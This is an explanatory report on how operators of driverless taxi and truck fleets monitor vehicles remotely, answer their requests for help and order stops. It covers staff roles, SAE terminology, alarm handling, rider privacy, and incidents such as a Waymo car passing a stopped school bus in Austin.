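# Remote monitoring and emergency stops for driverless vehicle fleets

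## Who watches, who advises and who can stop a driverless vehicle

A driverless vehicle is a taxi, shuttle or truck that travels on public roads with nobody at the controls. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of onboard hardware and software, does the driving. Staff in an operations centre, which may be one room or several linked sites, watch the fleet, answer requests from vehicles and passengers, and send crews to vehicles that cannot continue. During trials, a trained employee who can order a stop may also ride in the vehicle. These people have different views of the vehicle and different powers over it, and most of them cannot control it at all, so the term "remote control" does not fit them all.

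### A blocked lane

A driverless taxi carrying one passenger might reach cones that road workers have put out at an odd angle, and the ADS might be unable to tell which of two lanes they close. The taxi would stop before the cones and send a request to the operations centre. *Fleet response*, in which Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo describes its own support desk, includes a similar example.

An agent, the person who gives remote assistance, answers the request. At Waymo the agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the scene. The agent can confirm which lane the cones close, ask for a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path, but cannot steer or brake. The ADS checks the agent's answer against its own sensor data and may keep the taxi where it is.

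If the taxi stays where it is, the passenger calls rider support to find out what is going on. Support staff can explain the delay, change or end the booking, and pass on a request to get out. They work from the trip record and the conversation, so they cannot judge the traffic well. A fleet monitor, or an engineer on the same duty, sees the taxi on a map as one symbol among many and may notice that it has not moved for five minutes.

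Some operators also have a remote driver who can steer, brake and accelerate the car, but Waymo does not. Nathaniel Fairfield, a Waymo software engineer, told Reuters in 2021 that the company did not think remote humans "actually add safety" in that role, and he cited possible problems with the wireless connection (BusinessLIVE, *A secret weapon for self-driving car start-ups*). Waymo instead sends a roadside crew to drive the car away manually. If several taxis stop at the same cones, or an ambulance cannot get past, an incident manager takes charge, sends people out and closes the street to the rest of the fleet.

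On a trial service, a steward would sit in the taxi from the start, in a seat without driving controls. The steward has the best view of anyone because they see the road directly, without relying on a camera or network. They can order a stop before the taxi reaches the cones, but they cannot get it round them.

The table shows a typical division of the work, but operators differ, most of all on who may order a stop remotely.

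| Role | What the person sees | What the person may order | What the person cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet monitor or engineer | Position, status and alarms for many vehicles | Help from an agent or incident manager; at some operators, a stop | Drive, or follow every vehicle's video at once |
| Agent | Live video and the ADS's picture of the scene, for one vehicle at a time | An answer, a lane, a suggested path | Steer or brake |
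| Remote driver | Video and vehicle data, after a delay | Steering, braking and acceleration | Keep control when the connection fails |
| Rider support | The booking, and whatever the passenger reports | A new destination or an end to the trip | Judge the traffic or choose a manoeuvre |
| Incident manager | Reports from all the other staff | Crews, calls to the police, a closed street or area | Handle each vehicle personally |
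| Steward | The road and the cabin, directly | A stop | Steer, or drive on afterwards |
| Recovery crew | The vehicle and its surroundings, on arrival | Manual driving or a tow | Help before they get there |

One person may hold several of these roles. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) explain that German law allows a single "technical supervisor" to approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed, suggest a different one and deactivate the vehicle. The vehicle must still check each manoeuvre and refuse any that would put people at risk.

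The taxi in the example stopped and sent a request, but that does not always happen. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo reported that on 18 May 2026 seven of its vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The ADS had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. An agent who waits for requests can do little about a closure that the ADS has not recognised. The passenger may be the first to notice. The Washington Times (2026) quoted one passenger, Elliot Slade, as saying that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

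Waymo's remedy included new software and more scope for remote assistance once a vehicle had entered such a zone. Every driverless vehicle had the software by 29 June, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Waymo said none involved a collision or injury. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped offering freeway trips nationwide.

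### What the standard terms mean

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International, last revised in 2021. It starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which covers controlling steering and speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or route.

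An automated driving system (ADS) can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term ADS only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the ADS does all the driving and handles its own failures without relying on anyone to step in, but only under certain conditions. Level 5 has no such restriction. The driverless taxis now in service are Level 4.

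The conditions make up the *operational design domain*, the circumstances for which engineers designed the system. They can include geography, weather, time of day and the type of road or traffic, according to the SAE text as described in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026). A domain might consist of mapped city streets below a certain speed, in any weather except heavy snow. The cones matter because a construction site may lie outside the domain even when every street around it lies inside.

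When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. "Minimal" is relative, so a vehicle in this condition is not necessarily safe. In earlier work, Brettin and two of his co-authors simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this response unsafe, given their assumptions about braking and reaction times. SAE gives stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

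### Advice or driving

SAE defines the two main kinds of remote help. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere responds to an event by giving a driverless vehicle information or advice, so that it can continue its trip when the automated driving system (ADS) meets something it cannot manage. In *remote driving*, a remote driver performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, or the fallback when that task fails.

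On the wording alone, an agent who draws a path around the cones is a borderline case, because a path is advice but planning manoeuvres is also part of the driving task. Shi and her colleagues, from German research institutes, universities and industry, propose settling such cases by checking which stage of the driving software uses the person's input. They divide the software's work into three stages. In the *Sense* stage, it locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts their movement. In the *Plan* stage, it chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, then a path, then a speed along that path. In the *Act* stage, controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Under their test, the person is giving remote assistance if the vehicle uses their input only at the Sense or Plan stage, and is driving if the input goes straight to the Act stage.

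Telling the ADS that cones close the left lane is assistance at the Sense stage. Suggesting a path is assistance at the Plan stage, provided the ADS can still reject it. By this test, Waymo's agents, as Waymo describes them, only give assistance.

The equipment on an agent's desk does not determine whether the agent is driving the vehicle remotely or assisting it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. An agent with a steering wheel and pedals might "drive" straight over the shadow on the screen, but if the vehicle uses this input only as confirmation that the way is clear, the agent is providing remote assistance. The test is precise, but a visitor to an operations centre cannot apply it by watching people work. An inspector would need to know what the vehicle's software does with the input.

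Assistance is not always the less demanding option. If the agent tells the ADS that it may drive through an area where it had detected an object, the ADS may disregard the object. It may also be outside its operational design domain, where nobody can rely on it to avoid a collision. Shi and colleagues hold that the agent must monitor the vehicle continuously outside that domain, but they regard monitoring after the advice as optional inside it.

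A remote order to stop fits neither SAE definition well, because it doesn't help the trip continue or involve sustained driving. In a 2025 paper summarised by Shi and colleagues, Wolf and others put such orders in a separate category, *remote intervention*, along with releasing a vehicle to start or continue, switching off the ADS or the vehicle, and sounding the horn. Shi and colleagues leave this category out of their own scheme and count switching off a defective vehicle as remote assistance, although their definition of assistance also refers to helping the trip continue. The separate category is more useful for writing procedures, since permission to halt a vehicle is distinct from permission to advise it.

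Usage still varies a good deal beyond this, and the same word in two documents may not mean the same thing:

- *Teleoperation* is a synonym for all remote operation in some texts and for remote driving alone in others. SAE avoids the word because the literature does not define it consistently.
- *Remote management* covers driving, monitoring and assistance in a 2024 paper that Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom submitted to a United Nations road safety body. In a 2022 survey by Bogdoll and others it covers only the work that is not driving, such as dispatching and talking to passengers.
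- The industry group 5GAA writes of "indirect control" and "direct control" where SAE has assistance and driving, and it includes the choice of a new route.
- *Remote monitoring* is a third kind of remote operation for some authors. Shi and colleagues treat it as a part of the other two, on the ground that people monitor well only when they know what they are looking for.
- SAE allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, as long as the person is out of the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. Most other definitions place the remote driver outside.

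The last difference affects stewards, because SAE would call someone in the passenger seat with a handheld steering device a remote driver. From here on, remote driving means direct control by a person elsewhere, and a steward is someone aboard who can order a stop.

### Why a vehicle stops, and where

Orders to stop differ in their reason and in the manoeuvre they require. An emergency stop is for immediate danger, while a comfort stop, made at the next suitable place, is for someone aboard who feels unwell or uneasy or wants to get out. The vehicle either halts where it is (an in-lane stop) or moves out of traffic first (a pull-over).

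Both emergency stops and comfort stops can take place in the lane or at the roadside, although people tend to associate emergencies with the lane and comfort with the kerb. If a taxi is about to roll in among road workers, it should halt in its lane at once. If a passenger smells smoke on a fast road, the danger is also immediate, but driving a few more seconds to reach the shoulder may be much safer than stopping in front of a truck. A passenger who feels sick can usually wait for a gap at the kerb, but on a narrow street lined with parked cars, the next suitable place to stop may be the lane itself. A button marked "stop" could trigger either manoeuvre, so the person who presses it ought to know beforehand which one will follow.

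The ADS can also stop with no order from anyone, because it has met a fault or the edge of its operational design domain.

### From the driver's seat to a distant desk

The first human fallback, the person expected to help when the ADS cannot cope, was a safety driver in the driver's seat. A safety driver can do everything an ordinary driver can, and early systems needed that. One former Waymo employee told Reuters that during testing in San Francisco in 2021 he intervened roughly 30 times a day, sometimes because the car was braking too late for a red light.

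Some companies next moved the safety operator to the passenger seat. In October 2020 Cruise, then majority-owned by General Motors, began running five cars in San Francisco at night with a person in the front passenger seat who could stop the vehicle at any time. Pony.ai, which now runs robotaxis in several Chinese cities, put a safety operator with a red stop button in the passenger seat of its cars in California. Its chief executive, James Peng, planned to remove that person the following year and have a remote operator monitor the vehicles and guide them out of trouble. These details come from the report carried by BusinessLIVE, which also quotes Elliot Katz, co-founder of a company that sold remote driving technology, as saying that remote human help had been a "dirty little secret" of the industry only a few years earlier.

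Each move took powers away from the person. The driver could steer, brake and carry on; the steward can stop the vehicle; an agent at a desk can usually only advise it. The ADS has to take over whatever the person gives up, including stopping sensibly when no help comes. Remote driving is the exception, since it gives the controls back to a distant person. The start-up Halo built its Las Vegas service around remote staff who drove cars over a mobile network.

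The industry also did not move all at once. Waymo started a commercial robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2018, but in 2021 it was still preparing to open in San Francisco with safety drivers. A company may have people in all three places at the same time, in different cities.

### How many vehicles there are

The best recent count of driverless vehicles is 4,488, all of them Waymo's. It comes from two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reports the number and reads each recall as covering Waymo's entire US driverless fleet.

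A recall is a fairly good source for the size of a driverless fleet. Waymo owns all the vehicles concerned, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, shows that Waymo includes vehicles based on whether they are capable of driverless operation. Not all of the 4,488 will be carrying passengers at any given moment, since some will be charging or in a workshop. The figure of 3,871 in the July filing covered only fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure growth.

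Figures for other companies measure different things. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That is the whole fleet, and the number running with no staff aboard may be smaller. For Tesla, the enthusiast site Tesla Mag found 1,302 vehicles in the Texas state register on 11 November, five more than Waymo had there (*Robotaxi au Texas*, 2026). Registration permits a vehicle to run without a driver, but the register does not show whether the vehicle is in service or carries a safety employee. Adding these figures together would therefore not give a meaningful total.

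*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, with the expansion funded partly by $5 billion of new debt.

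## Monitoring the fleet from an operations centre

Every driverless vehicle sends its operations centre a stream of readings called *telemetry*. Staff who have only telemetry may know where every vehicle is but not much about how any of them is driving.

### What a vehicle reports

MOIA, a ride-pooling company owned by Volkswagen, publishes a list of the data its control centre monitors during test rides, which still have safety drivers aboard. The list includes location, route, speed, seat belts, cabin temperature, battery level and technical status. At every departure and arrival, staff also connect briefly to the cabin cameras to check that riders are seated and belted, the doors are secure and bags are out of the way. The vehicle continues only once staff approve.

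Motional's *Controlling the Fleet* (2024) describes the robotaxi developer's command centre in Las Vegas, where a large screen shows the status of every active car. A specialist can open one car's dashboard to see its tyre pressure, sensor condition, destination and route. Cabin sensors show whether too many people have got in or someone is trying to open a door while the car is moving. If a sensor fails, staff can call the car back to the garage.

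A single reading is seldom enough to tell whether something is wrong. A speed of zero is normal at a red light but worrying on a freeway, so a fleet monitor also needs the car's position and the time since it last moved. An unfastened belt matters more at 50 km/h than at the kerb. Checking the cabin temperature becomes urgent when a car has stopped in summer heat with somebody inside.

Staff also need to know how old each reading is. If the connection drops, the map may keep showing the last known position and speed, and the car will appear to be working normally. The display should mark such readings as out of date.

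### Watching all the time or waiting for an alarm

Staff at an operations centre can watch the vehicles continuously or wait until software raises an alarm. Seven US developers described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, and most rely on the vehicle to signal when it needs help. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at the truck developer Aurora respond when a truck requests support, and that the truck should remain safe even if nobody answers.

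Waymo states most explicitly in its letter that its agents are "not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles". The automated driving system (ADS) contacts an agent when more context might help, sometimes even when it could proceed confidently without help, and the agent usually returns to a shared pool within seconds. Tesla's agents watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will, because software assigns each connection. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes its staff as monitoring the fleet but not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request.

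German law similarly doesn't require the technical supervisor to watch continuously, but the supervisor must evaluate the status signals that a vehicle sends, as Shi and colleagues explain. They call help *reactive* when the ADS requests it and *proactive* when a person spots the need first, which is possible only if someone is already watching.

Staffing needs explain much of the preference for alarms. In February Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If each agent had watched four vehicles, Waymo would have needed about 750 agents to cover the fleet.

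Operators who watch their screens continuously can notice things that nobody programmed the vehicle to report, such as a road worker waving it back or a rider climbing out of a window. But an operator looking at one screen misses what happens on the others. Alarms let a small staff focus on the vehicles that need attention, provided the software has detected the problem.

Most centres need both methods because they suit different data. Software can check every battery and door continuously, and a fleet monitor can look over the map for patterns. Live video is worth opening when either finds something odd.

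### When the ADS is wrong and raises no alarm

An ADS that misreads a scene with high confidence will not request remote help, as happened when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026. On a fleet map, such a car could look normal, with steady speed, fastened belts and no fault showing.

The problem extends beyond construction sites to emergency scenes. In early July, NHTSA wrote to developers that some driverless cars had driven through these scenes, ignored flares and cones, and obstructed ambulances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

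Even with continuous video, remote monitors would not catch all of these errors in time. In Los Angeles, a Waymo taxi drove through an intersection where police were making a high-risk arrest. Waymo told Good Morning America that the car was near the scene for "no more than 15 seconds". In that time, a remote monitor would have had to look at the right screen, understand the scene, decide whether stopping there was safer than leaving, and send the order. A steward in the car would have had a better chance of responding in time because they would already have been looking through the windscreen.

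Remote monitoring is more useful when an error lasts for minutes, such as when a car keeps driving along a closed road. Even then, the centre needs information from outside the automated driving system (ADS). It can compare vehicle positions with road closures reported by the city, and treat a worried call from a passenger as a possible sign of a driving error. It can also compare vehicles with each other. If three cars stop at a junction and a fourth drives through, staff should check all four.

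### One alarm, from detection to log entry

Waymo's account of how it handles a collision outlines a complete alarm, but the details of a good handover have to come from other sources.

1. **Detection.** The ADS detects an impact and looks for a place to pull over. Waymo designs the alert to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but the car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision.
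2. **Triage.** The person who receives the alert opens the video and decides whether there has been a crash. They need to establish whether anyone is hurt, whether the car is still moving and whether it is blocking traffic.
3. **Handover.** Waymo's Event Response Team, a group of senior agents based in the United States, deals with collisions, speaks to the rider and the police, and coordinates towing. The first person should pass on the location, the number of riders, any injuries and whatever they have already told the riders. They should keep the case until a named colleague accepts it.
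4. **Log entry.** Waymo records every interaction between an agent and a vehicle. After a crash, the response team adds photographs, police reports and sensor logs for the company's reports to regulators.

The log should show when the alarm appeared, when an agent opened it, what the agent ordered and what the vehicle did. If logging starts only when the agent opens the alarm, a four-minute wait in the queue goes unrecorded.

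May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, records every proposal from an agent in the vehicle log and creates a ticket so that someone can review it. German rules go further when a vehicle has stopped itself in a minimal risk manoeuvre. Before the vehicle leaves that state, the technical supervisor must investigate what triggered the manoeuvre, judge whether it was necessary and document the findings.

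Operators can easily lose track of an open case at a shift change. Waymo gives its typical shifts as 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am. Each overlaps the next by an hour, which leaves time to hand over unresolved cases.

### Ranking alarms

The companies generally keep their escalation rules confidential. A centre can still rank alarms by what would happen if nobody responded, instead of handling them in the order they arrive. The times below are suggestions that a centre would need to adjust to its own roads and staff.

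| Priority | Examples | Time to first response |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A moving vehicle entering a closed road; a collision; smoke; a rider who may not be breathing | Seconds |
| Urgent | A vehicle stopped in a live lane or in an ambulance's way; a rider who is breathing but does not answer | Under a minute |
| Prompt | A question from a vehicle that has stopped safely; an unfastened belt at the kerb | A few minutes |
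| Routine | Slightly low tyre pressure; a dirty cabin; a low battery close to a depot | After the trip |

An alert's priority should change with the circumstances. A low battery becomes urgent if the car cannot reach a safe place, and an unanswered question becomes urgent if traffic builds up behind the car. When ten vehicles report the same blocked road, staff should see one incident listing all ten vehicles.

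Doubtful alarms need separate treatment because an alarm can be uncertain and still serious. A faint sign of fire deserves attention before a definite report of a spilled drink. Staff can first take a quick look at the video, then decide whether to stop the car or call the fire brigade. If too many alarms are false, staff will begin to discount them, so the centre should count false alarms as well as missed incidents.

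### Attention and workload

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A fleet display is busier than Mackworth's dial, so the result may not carry over exactly, but operators on a quiet night shift face the same basic difficulty.

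Waiting for alarms reduces that problem, but it means an agent joins a vehicle in the middle of an event and has to build up *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is around the vehicle and what is likely to happen next. In February 2026 Representative Buddy Carter cited situational awareness when he asked the US transport department to investigate Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Moving the job to the United States would not remove this part of the concern, because an agent in Arizona also has to work out an unfamiliar scene.

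Two German research projects from 2025, both cited by Shi and colleagues, examined the work of remote agents. Walocha and colleagues modelled the mental workload of remote assistance using eye tracking, skin conductance and cardiovascular measures. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth used a field study in the Campus FreeCity project to develop recommendations for operations centre displays. Physiological measures might help a centre notice that an agent is overloaded. To find out whether the agent is missing hazards, the centre would have to test detection directly, for example by inserting simulated events into a shift and counting how many the agent detects.

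The developers' letters cover working hours in more detail than attention. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, leaving 6 hours 55 minutes of active work in a shift. Tesla's agents typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. Tesla's software is also meant to detect inattention. Aurora assigns 12-hour day or night shifts and tells staff to leave their workstations during breaks. Senator Markey's office (2026) called the industry's arrangements "a patchwork of safety practices".

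These hours are hard to compare without knowing how busy the agents are. An agent who answers a few requests an hour may struggle to stay alert, while one who answers them back to back may find it hard to think each one through.

The performance measures have a larger gap, because they cover only requests for help that somebody received. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, Motional on successful assistance and the time taken, and Tesla audits a random selection of help requests. None of these measures would include a vehicle that drove past a barrier without asking for help.

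### Riders who do not answer

Waymo uses cabin cameras to find lost property, check for dirt and enforce its rules. Staff may phone a car that has too many people in it, and Motor1's *How Do They Know?* describes one such call, to a group who tried to bring a fifth passenger. In December 2025, staff called a rider in San Francisco after the car detected "unusual activity". She was giving birth, and the staff contacted 911.

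Sleeping riders are a much more common problem. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute trip home in Los Angeles and woke nearly an hour after it ended to find firefighters opening the door. A remote assistant had called to him repeatedly through the speakers before phoning 911.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said only about 3% led to a hospital visit, which would be three of the 99. Austin officials put San Francisco's total at 250 for 2025, but San Francisco did not release a number. We can't calculate a rate for either city without the number of vehicle trips.

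A remote assistant can talk to a sleeping passenger and look at them, but can't shake them awake as a taxi driver could. If the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack and send crews to a passenger who is probably just asleep.

Waiting longer before calling would reduce wasted journeys but delay help in the few serious cases. For someone whose heart had stopped, Kasendar's hour would have been far too long. A centre should start timing when the trip ends and nobody gets out, with one short limit for making the first call and another for requesting emergency help. A clearer view of the rider's chest might prevent some 911 calls, but would mean closer surveillance.

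Waymo's David Margines argues that its cars may be safer in a medical emergency than a taxi whose driver does not know what to do. That is plausible if the rider can speak or the car detects the trouble quickly, but less convincing if the rider is silent and looks asleep.

### A suspected firearm

On 6 July 2026 a Waymo representative told police in San Mateo, California, that two riders seemed drunk and were firing what appeared to be a gun from the window. According to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), police said Waymo had described the riders passing a black firearm back and forth, and a visible recoil. The car pulled into a shopping centre car park, and Waymo staff told the riders the car had a fault.

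A police video described by 404 Media shows several officers approaching with guns drawn. The riders were two 15-year-old boys with alcohol and a toy gun that fires water beads. Police released them to their parents.

It is unclear how Waymo first learned of the incident. Police said its systems had detected the behaviour, but bystanders also photographed the boys hanging out of the windows. Waymo did not answer when asked how it found out, according to Ding (2026) in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*. The answer would show whether cabin monitoring worked without prompting or someone on the street reported the boys.

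Waymo had good reason to report what its staff saw, because even water beads can be dangerous when people shoot them from a moving car. But the staff could not tell a toy from a real firearm on camera, and their report brought armed officers to two children. In such reports, staff should separate what they observe from what they conclude, telling police that they see "a black object that recoils" but that nobody has confirmed it is a gun.

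The story about a fault is harder to judge. It may have kept the riders calm, which would have mattered if the gun had been real. But if operators use fault messages as a cover, riders may not believe genuine ones.

### The privacy objection

Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said that being alone in a car "makes you think it's private". In NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), she also noted that passengers may not know what behaviour leads to a call to the police. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT doubts that riders fully learn how companies will use the recordings. He accepts that carriers may have duties to report or protect, but warns against using those duties as a pretext for "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data".

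Waymo says it limits what data it collects and who looks at it. Its privacy policy states that the company records video during trips, but audio only during support calls or when riders switch the microphones on. Support staff may open live video in urgent circumstances, and the company says it does not use facial recognition to identify people. The security researcher Bruce Schneier thinks some supervision is reasonable and compares it to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror.

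A remote operator's brief live look into the cabin is comparable to a driver's glance, but a recording is less so, because police can request it later. San Mateo police asked Waymo for cabin footage as evidence. Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of cases. Those figures cover all Google platforms, so they do not show how often police obtain video from Waymo cars.

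Operators can reduce the intrusion and still check the cabin. Motional's driving assistance agents cannot see or hear the cabin, since they need only the exterior sensors to advise the ADS. MOIA's staff connect to the cabin cameras briefly at stops for routine safety checks.

Deletion rules have to cover every copy of the data. May Mobility says that it does not keep the raw data streamed to an agent after the session ends, but it also records agents' screens throughout their shifts. Unless the company applies a similar limit to the screen recordings, they may still contain some of the data it discards.

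## Answering a vehicle's request for help

An agent who receives a request has to understand a scene they have just started viewing, work out what information the ADS needs, and give an answer it can use. Most public detail about this process comes from Waymo.

### What triggers a request

A *trigger* is a situation that the ADS was not designed to handle. The term comes from *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), SAE International guidance written by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE. In Motional's *Smart Choices*, the trigger is uncertainty about how to proceed "safely and legally".

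An ADS may perceive the road well and still need permission to proceed for legal reasons. Darcyne Foldenauer, the AVSC's director, gave an example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and workers have sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder. The ADS detects the lines and could follow them, but it asks for confirmation because vehicles are not normally allowed to drive there. In a similar example from Waymo, a car on a blocked, narrow street has to make room for a truck. Waymo's cars do not normally cross private driveways, so an agent supplies the guidance.

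In both examples the agent approves an exception to a rule. A centre should handle requests for exceptions more strictly than a question about which lane is coned off, because a mistaken exception can put the vehicle where other road users do not expect it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common requests are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says all seven developers he questioned refused to disclose how often agents help their vehicles. Waymo says its ADS resolves the "vast majority" of such situations without help. Without a count of requests, outsiders cannot calculate how often agents answer wrongly.

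### What the vehicle does while it waits

The ADS keeps driving after it sends a request. Waymo's ADS continues to process sensor data while it waits and after the answer arrives, so it can continue without a reply if, for example, a delivery van blocking the lane drives off. Several developers told Markey's office that a vehicle unable to reach an agent in time will go to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road.

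Where a vehicle waits for an answer matters as much as how long it waits. A car stopped for a school bus is already where the law requires it to be, but one stopped halfway across a junction is in the way and may be in danger while the agent decides. The procedure should therefore specify, for each type of question, where the vehicle waits and what it does if no answer comes.

Answers also go out of date at different rates. "The cones close the left lane" may stay true all afternoon, but "the junction is clear" may be wrong two seconds later. Each answer therefore needs an expiry time. If the scene changes before the agent replies, the ADS should withdraw the question and notify the agent.

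### The forms an answer can take

Waymo's agents receive the vehicle's question along with the video and the three-dimensional picture of the scene. Waymo says agents and the ADS communicate mainly through questions and answers, and it reserves proposed paths for the most complex cases.

*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) draws on visits to operations centres for the US research organisation MITRE. It sorts interactions between agents and vehicles into approval, input and request. Someone writing a procedure will find it more useful to sort answers by what the ADS can check before acting on them.

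| Form of answer | Example | What the ADS can check | What it may be unable to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Yes, the cones close the left lane" | Whether the other lane is physically clear | What the road workers intended |
| Label | "That object is an empty bag" | Size, position and movement | What the object is |
| Lane | "Use the right lane" | Traffic and obstacles in that lane | Whether a police officer has closed it |
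| Path or waypoints | A line of points around a parked truck | Kerbs, obstacles and room to turn | Whether the rules allow the manoeuvre |

An agent can answer yes or no faster than they can draw a path, but a yes or no gives the ADS very little information, and none about how sure the agent was. If the agent draws a path, the ADS can compare every metre of it with its sensor data.

Zoox's agents, called "tacticians", can also guide a vehicle's path. They do this work at a centre in Foster City, California, according to the safety researcher Philip Koopman in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Both companies leave the driving to the ADS, but they differ more in what they promise about bad advice.

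### When an agent should pass a case on

Collisions at Waymo go to the Event Response Team, whose members hold a certification for complex cases, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not regulate, reports that a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California. An agent phoned 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

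A centre shouldn't leave the decision to escalate entirely to the agent, who may not realise that they have misunderstood the scene. A case should move to a senior colleague if:

- the agent cannot tell what the scene shows;
- the ADS rejects an answer, or repeats a question after receiving one;
- two agents disagree;
- somebody may be hurt, or police, firefighters or ambulance crews are present.

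### What the AVSC recommends

The AVSC's November 2023 guidance divides remote assistance into three steps: collecting data from the vehicle, identifying the trigger, and giving the agent's response. It includes examples of triggers, a list of data that might help the agent, and suggestions for training. It also distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, monitoring, dispatching and customer support, even where one person does several of these jobs.

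An operator could turn this outline into a working procedure by listing the data the agent will receive and the answers the agent may give for each trigger. In August 2026, the AVSC added guidance on training, qualification, assessment and human factors in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*. A European Union proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, could give the 2023 document some international standing by referring to it in United Nations guidance on automated driving.

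The most disputable part of the AVSC's approach is its position that remote assistance is not safety-critical. In its view, the vehicle is wholly responsible for driving safely, and remote agents only save the time and cost of sending someone to a stuck vehicle. Koopman, then an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent requests for help might be an economic concern but not a safety one. He saw the danger as a vehicle "driving confused without realizing it" and failing to ask for help.

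Rudin and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to build, test and operate remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risk. Koopman's more recent writing is closer to their position. Koopman writes in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that agents "very much have a role to play in safety" because they help to decide whether a traffic light is red or whether a robotaxi may pass a stopped school bus.

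### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a Waymo car with nobody aboard was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, in daylight and clear weather. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. A school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required the car to stop and stay stopped.

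NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The ADS sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound right lane.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
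6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. The NTSB published this account on 3 March as preliminary information and has not determined the cause.

Some press reports claimed more than the investigators had. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes a finding to the NTSB that it had not made. The agent's answer was wrong, but that does not explain why the agent gave it or why a single wrong answer was enough to release the car.

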